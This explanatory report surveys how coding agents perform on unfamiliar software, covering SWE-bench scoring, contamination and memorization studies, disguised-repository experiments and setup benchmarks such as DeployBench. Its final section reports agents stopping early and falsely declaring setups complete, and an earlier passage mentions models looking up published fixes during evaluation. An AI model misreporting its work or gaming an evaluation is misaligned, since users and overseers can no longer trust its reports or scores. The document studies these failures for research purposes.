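# Can machine-learning agents adapt to unfamiliar software environments? What they achieve on unseen codebases

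## What counts as unfamiliar, and how a software agent works

A software agent, or coding agent, is a language model that can run commands on a computer. It reads the output of each command and decides what to do next, which lets it install programs, search files, edit code and run tests. Researchers have mostly tested such agents on popular open-source projects, whose code and manuals were very likely in the model's training data. But much of the world's software may not be in that data, such as a company's billing system, a library released last month or a database that one office has built up over fifteen years. If the software is missing from the data, the agent has to find out during the task how it is built and how to run it.

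An agent adapts to unfamiliar software when it achieves a required result in software whose particulars, such as names, file layout, conventions and versions, were absent from its training data. The model's weights stay fixed, and no person prepares the environment. The agent can draw on general programming skill from training, but otherwise it can use only what it finds in the environment. That includes source code, documentation, tests, error messages and the running program's behaviour, as well as package servers and web pages if the agent can reach them, but not a colleague's answers.

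The last two conditions rule out help that is easy to overlook. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Retraining a model on a company's code may well improve its work there, but then the company's engineers have done the adapting. The environment is the operating system, packages, services, data and settings that the code needs to run. If an engineer has already installed these, much of a newcomer's work is done.

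### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one such loop, used by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The program around the model, called the harness (many papers write "scaffold"), first puts together a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, the permissions in force, the path of the working folder and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call, which ends the turn.

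That first prompt contains almost nothing about the project unless users have saved standing instructions. The agent has to gather the rest through the loop.

Tidegauge, an invented project, is a small Python program that reads water levels from harbour sensors. A user asks an agent to get it running and make its tests pass. The agent lists the files, opens the README and runs the installation command it finds there. The installation fails because the project's requirements file specifies version 1.21.2 of NumPy, a library for numerical work, which according to the error message needs a Python version older than 3.11. The agent checks the machine's Python version, which is 3.12. It changes the requirement to NumPy 1.26, which runs on Python 3.12, and the installation now succeeds. Then it runs the tests. 41 pass and one fails, with a message that NumPy has no attribute called "float", an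 old name that newer versions dropped. The agent finds the line and replaces the old name with Python's built-in float, and all 42 tests pass.

The model probably learned in training that NumPy 1.26 runs on Python 3.12, because NumPy is so common in public code. But the agent had to learn from error messages that tidegauge pins an old version and that one of its lines depends on a name that has since been removed, because training could not have supplied either fact.

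None of this changes the model's weights, so whatever the agent has learned during the session is either in the text that the harness sends to the model or in files on the disk. Bolin explains that Codex sends the full history with each request, so the text grows with every command. A model's software cuts text into pieces called tokens, and the model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, input and output together. This limits how far the text can grow. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Stratum*, measured about 4.2 bytes of text per token across six open-source repositories. By their count, the web framework Django alone comes to 6.2 million tokens, six times the largest context window in production use.

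An agent therefore works on a large codebase without ever seeing all of it. Sehgal and colleagues also found that, across 752 bug-fix commits in Django, Flask and scikit-learn, the median fix edits two files. Those files, plus every file they import or that imports them, made up 2.7% to 9.9% of the repository's Python code. This is only a rough guide to what an agent must read, because it ignores configuration, data and anything else a fix may depend on. But it suggests that selecting the right text is a bigger problem than fitting it in the model's context.

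Anthropic describes "context rot", in which a model recalls details less accurately as the number of tokens in its context window grows. When the text nears the window's limit, many harnesses compact it by having the model summarise the session so far and continue from the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also keeps the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic's engineers warn that overly aggressive compaction can drop a detail whose importance only becomes clear later. That risk is presumably greater in unfamiliar software, where the agent knows less about which details will matter.

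Files are more durable, so an agent can keep notes on disk and read them after a compaction or in a later session. In the tidegauge case, the corrected requirements file remains after the session ends, but the reason for the correction is lost unless the agent wrote it down.

The same model's performance also depends a good deal on the harness. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, describes a simple harness in *SWE-bench Verified*, with a basic loop, one tool for running commands, two for viewing and editing files, and a cap of 2 million newly processed tokens per task. When Epoch upgraded the harness, the environments and the token limits in February 2026, the scores of the models it re-evaluated rose significantly. *ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference. On 224 server-side programming tasks, GPT-5 succeeded on about half in one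 harness and on fewer than 20% in another. A low score may therefore be due to the model or the harness.

### Degrees of unfamiliarity

"Unseen" means absent from the model's training data. A task, a repository, a library or a language can be unseen when the others are not, so each use of the word should specify what is unseen.

The least unfamiliar case is a new task in a known public repository. A bug reported in Django last week is new, but training already covered Django's files, its function names and years of questions about it, so an agent may go straight to the right file largely from memory. An agent lacks this advantage in an unknown public repository, which may be too small or too recent to have affected training. Still, its developers wrote it for strangers, so it will often have a README, an ordinary folder layout and packages that anyone can download. Private code can lack all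 three. Its conventions may be unique to one company, its packages may come from an internal server, and some of what a newcomer needs to know may not be written down.

When a library is unknown, the repository around it may be ordinary, but the agent has to call functions whose names, arguments and side effects the model has not encountered before. If the agent guesses by analogy with a better-known library, its code can look right but call a function that doesn't exist. In an unknown language, the grammar is unfamiliar too, so any line the agent writes could contain this kind of error.

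This order is only rough. Private code in plain Python may well give an agent less trouble than a public project in a language with a few hundred users. Tidegauge was an unseen repository with a known library in a known language. Unfamiliar tasks can also be easy, and a one-line repair in an unseen repository can be easier than fixing a subtle bug in Django. If an agent scores lower on unseen repositories than on known ones, the gap can be attributed to unfamiliarity only after checking that the tasks were equally hard.

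### How benchmarks score an agent

Most later tests copy or react to the format of one benchmark, SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it in *SWE-bench* from some 93,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python repositories on the hosting site GitHub. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the project's tests. After further checks, 2,294 tasks remained. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the repair, and must edit the code to resolve the issue. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human repair changes about 33 lines in 1.7 files. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, but it ran without an agent loop. A search algorithm chose which files to show it, and the model wrote a single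 patch. The team behind SWE-bench now also maintains a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages and a set of issues with images. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists other benchmarks based on SWE-bench, including one for adding features.

Many of the original tasks were unfair. For example, the test for one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn required a warning whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the issue, because the developers had settled on it while discussing the pull request. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. They rejected 68.3%, and 500 of the remaining tasks became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's model GPT-4o solved 16% of the original set and 33.2% of Verified. Verified has since lost much of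 its credibility because of both contamination (the presence of its tasks or solutions in training data) and flaws that the screening missed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently.

Two groups of tests are used to score the agent's change. Fail-to-pass tests fail before a correct change and pass after it, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the change and must still pass afterwards, so they check whether the agent broke anything else. The typical SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The agent doesn't see the tests used to score it. Once it has finished, the evaluation program restores the original code, adds the tests, applies the agent's change and runs the tests. Jimenez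 and colleagues count a task as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and they give no credit for a partly correct repair. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

The same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so its performance is measured by pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Most papers estimate pass@1 from one run per task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested how reliable that estimate is. They ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs for each configuration and 60,000 attempts in all. The estimate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs they used. A new agent that beats an old one by two points, on one run each, may therefore not be better.

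A related figure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The usual estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Run the agent n times on a task, where n is at least k, and let c be the number of successes. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures, and what is left over is the share with at least one success. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task and succeeds in three. For k = 5 there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups, of which C(7, 5) = 21 consist of failures only, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. For k = 1 the formula gives 3/10, the plain success rate. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks.

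Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut of putting the measured success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate. The result is too low on average because the measured rate is uncertain and (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p. For the success rate of 0.3 and k = 5, the shortcut gives 0.83.

Pass@1 and pass@k can differ widely. In runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, the open model DeepSWE-preview reached 34.4% at pass@1 and 52.9% at pass@5, but it solved only 15.5% of the tasks in every one of five attempts. Pass@k assumes a judge who already has the right tests and can pick out the good attempt. In an unfamiliar codebase there is often no such judge, so pass@1 is normally the fairer measure of adaptation.

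In most code-repair benchmarks, none of these figures covers installation, because engineers build the environment before the agent starts. Jimenez and colleagues did this by hand. For each release of each project, they read the README and contributor guide, worked out the Python version, packages and installation command, and discarded candidate tasks that wouldn't install or run. Later teams have automated this work. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a system in which several agents write the installation files, but they too finish before the agent under test starts. Epoch AI runs each task in a container, a sealed-off Linux system with the required packages installed and no network connection, and leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. An agent given tidegauge in this form would never have encountered the NumPy error. SWE-bench resolve rates therefore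 don't measure whether an agent can get a project running. This omission matters because on the ABC-Bench tasks that included setup, GPT-5 got the software built and started less than half the time, yet passed more than 80% of the functional tests once it was running.

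## Separating adaptation from memory of the code

An agent that fixes a bug in Django at the first attempt may have searched the code, read the functions involved and worked out what was wrong. Or it may have gone straight to the right file because its training data covered Django's layout, or reproduced a repair that Django's developers published years ago. All three count equally toward the resolve rate, but only the first is good evidence of how the agent would do with code it hasn't seen, such as a company's billing system.

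A score on public code can therefore reflect two kinds of memory as well as adaptation. The model may have memorized the task (the issue, the fix or the tests) or the repository (its names, folder layout and coding conventions).

### What models remember of SWE-bench

A model can train on a benchmark's solutions even if nobody trains it on the benchmark itself. Companies collecting training code usually want a recent copy of each repository, and a copy made in 2023 normally still contains a repair from 2019. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) searched for such repairs in The Stack v2, a public collection of training code that runs to September 2023. It contained all 12 repositories used in SWE-bench Verified and 78.9% of the repairs.

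Most model companies don't disclose their training data, so Wu and colleagues also devised a test that needs only a model's text output. They pick snippets that recur within a repository and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from what precedes it. The model receives the text up to that word, and it scores a hit if the word appears among its answers. If a model that has never seen the repository scores a hit with probability P₀, then its probability of scoring at least k hits in n trials is

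p = Σ C(n, i) · P₀^i · (1 − P₀)^(n−i), summed from i = k to n

With P₀ = 0.1, a model that scored 12 hits in 50 trials would have a p-value of about 0.003, so chance would be a poor explanation. The full method also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words. By this test, every closed model that Wu and colleagues examined had trained on the benchmark's repositories.

For each model, they then counted a task as clean if its repair was no longer in the repository at the model's training cutoff. The ten best leaderboard entries of October 2025 had slightly lower resolve rates on the clean tasks than on the full set, with relative drops of 5.2% to 11.8%. The top entry resolved 78.8% of all 500 tasks and 74.7% of its 174 clean ones. More than half of that drop is probably due to the clean set's larger share of hard tasks rather than to memory. About 14% of the clean tasks are rated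 as one to four hours' work, against 8% of the full set. If the top entry had resolved clean tasks of each difficulty at the same rate as in the full set, it would have scored 76.3% on them.

Older models lost far more, up to 42.5% for one from 2023, so memory of repairs seems to matter less than it did. But we can learn little from the comparison about memory of the repository, because even the clean tasks come from projects that the models had trained on.

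Remembering a repair doesn't guarantee success, either. Wu and colleagues looked at 30 tasks that all ten leading entries failed, even though the repair was probably in the training data. In 16 of them, the agents changed the wrong part of the code.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives more direct evidence of memorization than a statistical test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, varying its approach over 15 turns to draw out details. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the exact repair, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed in another repair and quoted a comment from that repair word for word. GPT-5 had access to the answers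 and could have given hints, although OpenAI used another model to check for this. OpenAI published a few transcripts but no count of affected tasks, so the audit shows that all three models had seen some of the solutions, but not how many.

The other half of the audit is the review of 138 tasks mentioned earlier, each checked by at least six engineers. They found faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is about a sixth of the benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a particular implementation. For example, one task from the code checker pylint requires a function called "get_annotation", but that name doesn't appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that isn't described in the issue.

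A model that has memorized details of a project's later versions can pass tests that require something the issue doesn't specify, while a model new to the project would fail them even if its repair were good. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included a note that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1. For a model that already solves most of the fair tasks, the last few points on SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI now labels "Flawed", may therefore depend more on what it has memorized than on how well it repairs code.

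Memory of a repository is harder to isolate than memory of a repair. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues (2025) in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench's repositories and up to 53% for others. The second figure suggests that models can infer many paths from general conventions, although the other repositories may also have been in the training data. The same paper cites a manual check by Aleithan and colleagues (2024), who found that the issue or its comments already contained the solution in 32.67% of successful repairs, so an agent could make those repairs with neither memory nor much understanding.

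### Four remedies

Benchmarks such as SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Live keep adding issues that are newer than the models under test, so the models can't have trained on the repairs. They may still know the repositories well from training. Once a newer model trains on an issue, that issue can no longer rule out memory of the repair. Not every company publishes its training cutoff dates, and where a date was missing, Wu and colleagues assumed that training had ended three months before release. The supply of new issues is also small, with 110 tasks in SWE-rebench's set for March 2026.

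Another approach is to test agents on code that companies have a legal reason not to train on. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), let anyone use and change a program, but whoever distributes a modified version must release it under the same terms. A company that sells access to a closed model may prefer not to risk finding out how those terms apply to training data. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes a collection of tasks designed to limit contamination. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a set of benchmarks, draws on the same repositories and explicitly relies on their copyleft licences.

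A copyleft licence doesn't stop anyone from downloading the code, and outsiders can't check whether a company left it out of its training data. When OpenAI repeated its questioning on SWE-bench Pro, it found contamination there too, but far less often, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) compared agents' work with the reference answers in *SWE Atlas* and found no clear sign of leaked solutions. Copyleft code may therefore be less exposed than Django, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Exposure could explain some of that rise.

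Private code gives the best assurance that both the task and the repository are unseen, which is why part of SWE-bench Pro is private. It also prevents models from looking up published fixes during evaluation. Newer models have done this, and Scale Labs changed its dataset in response.

Outsiders can't inspect tasks built on private code. OpenAI's engineers found the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them, and a private benchmark may have just as many. Testing a model through its maker's service also sends the maker the code, which then stays unseen only if the maker keeps it out of later training. A private project can still contain familiar code. When Wu and colleagues tried their memory test on repositories too new to be in The Stack v2, it sometimes gave false positives, and 90.3% of these came from fragments that the new projects had copied from older ones.

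Scores on private code, fresh issues and copyleft code are also hard to compare with other scores, because a lower score may only mean that the tasks are harder.

Disguising a known repository avoids this. The experimenter changes names or code without changing what the program does, then runs the agent on both versions. If the agent does worse on the disguised version, the task can't be the cause, because it is the same in both. *When Names Disappear* (2025) gives some reason to expect names to matter here. It tested whether models work out what a program does with unfamiliar inputs or fall back on memorised outputs. Models sometimes fell back on memorised outputs, but they did so much less often, and in many cases never, once the experimenters had obscured the variable names.

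Disguising the code may make it confusing to anyone, and the agent may still recognize it.

### The SchrodingerRepo experiment

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, built SchrodingerRepo, which disguises the code differently for each run. Before using it, they tested what models could recall of SWE-bench Verified without access to any code. Human experts split each issue into pieces, from general to specific. The model received the task's identifier and the first few pieces, then more each round, and the experts judged whether its answers contained correct details that the prompt hadn't revealed. They graded the evidence by what the model recalled: nothing valid, the files or symbols involved, the logic of the repair, or concrete content of the patch or tests.

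Each model showed evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled material from the patch or tests. The lower figure is more convincing because a model that knows Django can often name the right file from a description of a bug it has never seen. Some of the 65% may therefore be memory of the repository or good guessing, and it is hard to say how much without running the same test on issues newer than the models.

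SchrodingerRepo then changes each task at four levels.

1. A language model rewrites the issue in other words, and a second model checks that no requirement has gone missing.
2. A translator renames the project's own classes, functions, files and folders. It splits names into parts and replaces each part consistently, so that Django's QuerySet becomes LedgerSuite and "Query" becomes "Ledger" wherever else it occurs. Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay the same. The real files don't change either: the translator converts everything the agent reads into the new names, and converts the agent's commands back before they run.
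3. The system shuffles the order of functions and classes within a file. It first works out which definitions need others to come before them, then picks at random among the orders that respect this.
4. An agent rewrites the code around the bug in a different form that behaves the same way, bug included.

Levels 3 and 4 touch only the files or regions that the human repair changed, because processing whole repositories would have cost too much.

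Each level has its own validity check. For levels 3 and 4, the researchers ran the project's tests and kept a version only if the program still worked (every pass-to-pass test passed) and the bug was still there (the fail-to-pass tests failed). For level 2, the translator leaves the command itself unchanged and converts back only names it has shown to the agent. An engineer reviewed the rewritten issues. At every level, reviewers also compared 100 random samples with the originals and confirmed that the task was the same and the agent had equivalent information.

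All the agents ran in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, with at most 250 actions per task. The researchers averaged the results over three disguises of each task. The table gives pass@1 in percent on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | Code reordered | Code rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
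| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 |

With all four levels of disguise applied, pass@1 fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming caused most of the drop. It accounts for 7.4 of the 8.4 points GPT 5.1 lost, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash did no worse under all four levels than under renaming alone. Gemini's drop was the largest, but Gemini ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its figures aren't comparable with the others.

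The agents also took more actions under the full disguise, with the average rising by 62% for GPT 5.1, 76% for GPT-5.4-mini and 116% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Chen and colleagues sorted the extra actions by type for two of the models and found that 81.6% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 83.6% (DeepSeek-v4-Flash) were exploration, meaning moving around the folders, searching, reading and running small experiments. The rest were editing and testing. GPT-5.4-mini explored mostly by reading and searching, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash spent 31.4% of its extra actions running bits of code to see what they did.

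In one Django task, the bug was that Django overwrote a display method that users had defined. In the original repository, the agent searched Django's database folder for the method's name pattern, found the right file at once and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised version, it listed folders, searched source and test files, opened the renamed file and then read the surrounding code, tests and configuration for context. It submitted the same repair after 217 actions.

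Renaming also did the most harm in a smaller trial with 144 questions about three other repositories. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.35 to 65.71 under the full disguise. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score barely changed, from 72.97 to 72.42, but the model took 43% more actions.

### Whether the drop measures memory

Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to lost familiarity, but the disguise could also make a repository harder to work in, even for a model that doesn't know the original. To test this, they ran GPT-5.4-mini with and without the disguise on the 110 SWE-rebench issues from March 2026, all newer than the model. It solved 17.27% both times, but with the disguise it took 8% more actions and used 22% more input tokens. They conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues and doesn't make the tasks harder.

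The equal pass rates are weak support for this because they come from one model, which solved only 19 of the 110 tasks (17.27%). On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes. A proportional loss here would be four or five tasks, or roughly 4 points. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores on 500 tasks can differ by up to 6 points between identical runs, so chance could easily hide a loss that small. The 19 tasks are presumably the easiest, and an agent may solve those whatever the files are called.

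The figures on effort are better evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise raised GPT-5.4-mini's input tokens by 255%, more than ten times the increase on fresh issues. If strange names added the same difficulty to both sets of issues, the two increases should have been closer. The increases were also larger in old and widely used repositories, which models are more likely to know. But these projects tend to be big, and an agent that gets lost in a big project has more to search. This pattern therefore fits the memory explanation without establishing it.

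Even if memory is the cause, the contrast doesn't show which kind of memory. SWE-rebench controls the date of the issue, not the age of the project. An agent that had relied on knowing the repository should have done worse there too, at least in projects it knew. If the pass rate did hold, then either most of the projects were obscure or the losses on SWE-bench Verified came largely from forgotten repairs rather than from unfamiliar code. These two explanations lead to quite different predictions of how an agent will do in private code.

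Renaming raises a further doubt because it removes useful information along with familiarity, and may mislead. A newcomer who has never seen Django can guess that "QuerySet" holds the results of a database query, but its replacement, "LedgerSuite", suggests something to do with accounting. Replacing each name with an equally descriptive synonym would separate the two effects. So would comparing the drop on tasks whose repair the model had recalled with the drop on tasks where it had recalled nothing. Chen and colleagues had the recall grades needed for this comparison, but their published results don't include it.

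In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check on whether agents rely on memory of the code. They rewrote the code in 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, using 14 kinds of change that don't affect a program's behaviour, such as swapping the branches of a condition, renaming local variables or inserting code that never runs. Four models, each in two harnesses, attempted every task 20 times in its original form and once in each of 20 rewritten versions. The largest average loss was 6.7 points, and the loss was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark.

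Rewriting the code lowered scores slightly less on SWE-bench Verified than on SWE-bench Pro. Averaged over the models, the loss was 1.3 points on Verified and 1.9 on Pro in one harness, and 1.9 and 3.7 in the other. If these losses measured memory, they should be larger on Verified, the more contaminated of the two. So an agent may do worse on rewritten code for reasons unrelated to memory. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a term from the issue and was misled by dead code that the researchers had planted with the same term in it. In another, MiniMax M2.5 saw in the project's history that someone had just altered the code, and it undid the alterations before starting work.

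But the two sets of tasks are small and differ in more than contamination, and three tasks account for about two-thirds of the largest loss. Mahmud and colleagues also left the names of classes, functions and files unchanged, so their results don't show how much renaming lowers performance. The losses they measured are comparable to those from reordering and rewriting in SchrodingerRepo, which ranged from 0.8 to 3.4 points.

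It is also unclear how far the SchrodingerRepo results extend to stronger models. Three of the four models were small, cheap versions of their makers' best, and OpenAI had already released several successors to the fourth, GPT 5.1. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, so disguising the code could lower their scores more, but they may also be better at navigating code they haven't memorised. Of the three models that attempted all 500 tasks, DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored highest and lost the fewest points. It also took far more actions than the two GPT models, with or without the disguise.

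## Installing and running an unfamiliar project

An agent that receives only a project's source code has to get the program running before it can run the tests or see what its changes do. In the ABC-Bench results mentioned earlier, most of GPT-5's failures on tasks that included setup happened at this stage.

To set up a project, an agent usually infers what the project requires, chooses a base system, installs packages, resolves conflicts between their versions, starts any services the program depends on, and runs a check. After an error at a late step, it often has to return to an early one.

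### Where each step breaks

The information needed to install a project is scattered across the README, package lists, build scripts, the settings of automated test servers and comments in the code. *EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) points out that these sources can be incomplete or contradict one another. For example, a package list may name every Python package but leave out a system library that one of them needs. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 survey in which 63% of developers reported inappropriate installation instructions as a common problem.

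An agent can also install the wrong package because a Python package's name may differ from the name used to import it. Code that imports "docx" may need the package python-docx, but a different package is named docx. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which the project's package list had the right name, but the agent lost track of it and installed the wrong package.

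The base system is the operating system or ready-made container image on which the agent installs everything else. A precompiled package may need a newer version of glibc, the C library that nearly all Linux programs use, than the base system provides. The agent may discover this only after installing the other software, and then has to start again from a different base. Programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU) also need a driver and a matching version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on its GPUs.

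The order of installation matters as well. Some Python packages contain C code that must be compiled, so the machine first needs a compiler and certain system files, which Python's own installer doesn't fetch. Each attempt reveals only the errors it gets far enough to reach, so an agent may learn that a system library is missing only after it has installed the compiler. An agent that can run commands and read the errors should therefore do better than a model that writes an installation script in one go. In Eliseeva and colleagues' tests on Java and Kotlin projects, GPT-4o set up 8.6% of the projects with a single script and 29.5% in an agent loop. On Python projects, the loop raised the figure only from 5.5% to 6.7%.

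Upgrading one package to fix an error can break another that needs the old version. Sometimes no available version works, and installing the project becomes a programming task. SILT, a data store published in 2011, doesn't compile on a current system because it relies on functions and types that newer libraries have dropped. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on setting it up. GPT-5.4-Mini fixed the easy cases, stopped and accurately reported that the setup was only partly complete. GPT-5.3-Codex got SILT running by writing a 52-line file that recreates the missing types in modern C++ and changing eight other files.

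A program can also install without errors and still not work. Suppose tidegauge, the invented harbour-sensor project, kept its readings in a PostgreSQL database. An agent could install every package and load every file without noticing that no database server was running, and only a test that stored a reading would fail. Pan and colleagues looked at the tests that still failed after their system had loaded a project's test files. Of these, 55.6% ended in an error that mainly means a service isn't running, and 21.9% in one caused by missing settings, such as an environment variable.

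*SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) reports that agents had success rates of only 20.0% to 53.3% when setting up local databases on a bare Linux system. It also reports that agents often made changes that didn't last. For example, if an agent sets a variable only in its own command session, the program may not start for a colleague who opens a new session.

The last step is to run something and judge from the result whether the setup is finished. A test suite can pass on an incomplete setup, because some projects silently skip tests when an optional package is missing. A successful import is even weaker evidence, since it shows only that Python can find and load the code.

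### DeployBench: research code on a bare machine

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published results on 51 tasks they had built from code that researchers released with papers between 2008 and 2025. Twenty-five tasks come from machine learning, 19 from computer systems and 7 from other sciences, and the code spans 11 programming-language ecosystems. The software needs a GPU in 22 tasks. Five tasks require the agent to compile a modified Linux kernel and start it in a virtual machine.

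The agent gets the paper, the code and a new cloud machine running Ubuntu Linux with no GPU drivers installed. It isn't allowed to use Docker, so it can't start from a prebuilt container image. It has 10 to 60 minutes, depending on the task.

A hidden verifier then runs a shortened version of one of the paper's experiments, such as a single pass of training. It searches the log for common errors like missing packages and crashes. If it finds none, it checks whether the experiment produced the expected output. The researchers wrote an installation script for every task and confirmed that all 51 scripts pass, so each task has at least one solution.

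All five models ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The table gives success rates in percent. "Legacy" means code that researchers released between 2011 and 2018 and haven't updated since 2020.

| Model | All tasks (51) | Machine learning (25) | Systems (19) | Other sciences (7) | Legacy (10) | Recent (41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0 | 52.0 | 52.6 | 42.9 | 40.0 | 53.7 |
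| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1 | 32.0 | 63.2 | 57.1 | 30.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5 | 16.0 | 31.6 | 57.1 | 20.0 | 29.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 |

Across all models, 29% of the runs succeeded. Machine learning, which includes all the GPU tasks, had the lowest success rate of any field, at 22%. The kernel tasks had a success rate of 24%, compared with 41% for the other systems tasks, but the kernel figure comes from only 25 runs, 6 of which succeeded.

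Agents succeeded in 20% of runs on legacy code and 31% on recent code. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to later changes in the surrounding software. Half of the legacy tasks required changes to make old code work with current compilers and libraries, compared with 3 of the 41 recent tasks. Every model did worse on the legacy tasks, but there were only ten of these, so a single task changes a model's score by 10 percentage points.

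To find out why runs failed, the researchers had a diagnostic agent inspect each failed machine and compare it with the working installation script. Its reports point to five recurring causes. At least one model failed on 50 of the 51 tasks, and the causes turned up in these as follows:

- packages that were missing or had the wrong version (41 tasks)
- failed compilation of components in languages such as C (41)
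- GPU problems, such as a missing driver or a package that could use only the ordinary processor (23)
- datasets, model files or outputs that were missing or in the wrong place (23)
- trouble with virtual machines, kernels or services (19)

These counts are approximate, because a language model wrote the diagnoses and keyword rules sorted them. Several causes often occur together. In one task, which reproduces a 2014 paper on image generation, the machine had the wrong version of the Theano library, no CUDA toolkit and an outdated copy of another library. The 19 tasks that no model solved had 3.5 causes on average, compared with 2.6 for tasks that only some models solved. But part of this difference arises because a task that all five models failed has more failed runs in which a cause can appear.

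After a command failed, agents in successful runs read logs or changed the command 53% of the time, compared with 36% in failed runs, where they more often waited or retried the same command. Repetition didn't necessarily cause the failures, because a harder task may also leave an agent with fewer things to try. The figures also depend on the harness, which counts a command as failed if it times out. This happened often with Gemini-3.1-Pro because it rarely set its own timeout.

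DeployBench doesn't show how agents handle unseen repositories. Wang and colleagues favored widely used public code, such as the GROMACS molecular simulator and QLoRA, a method for training language models. This code was very likely in the models' training data, so their scores may be higher than they would be on equally difficult private code.

### Stopping before the setup works

In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent stopped on its own before reaching the time or step limit. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are poor at judging whether they have finished.

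GPT-5.4-Mini and Grok-4.20 account for 70 of the 102 cases. The two best models stopped early in only 17 of their 52 failures and ran into a limit in the other 35. More time might raise the stronger models' scores, but each task had only one time budget, so the size of any gain is unknown.

Before stopping, each agent was supposed to write a file stating whether the setup had succeeded. In 60 of the 102 cases, the agent wrongly reported success. In another 32, it accurately reported a partial setup, which Wang and colleagues also count as a mismatch with the verifier. The three best models stopped early less often, but whenever they stopped early and failed, they had reported success.

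The AdaLoRA task shows how an agent can test its work and still be wrong. AdaLoRA adapts a language model by training a small number of extra weights and determining during training where they are most useful. The repository contains a library, loralib, and the scripts for the paper's experiments. GPT-5.3-Codex built a toy model from the library's components and ran it successfully, a stronger test than checking that loralib loads, then reported that the setup was complete.

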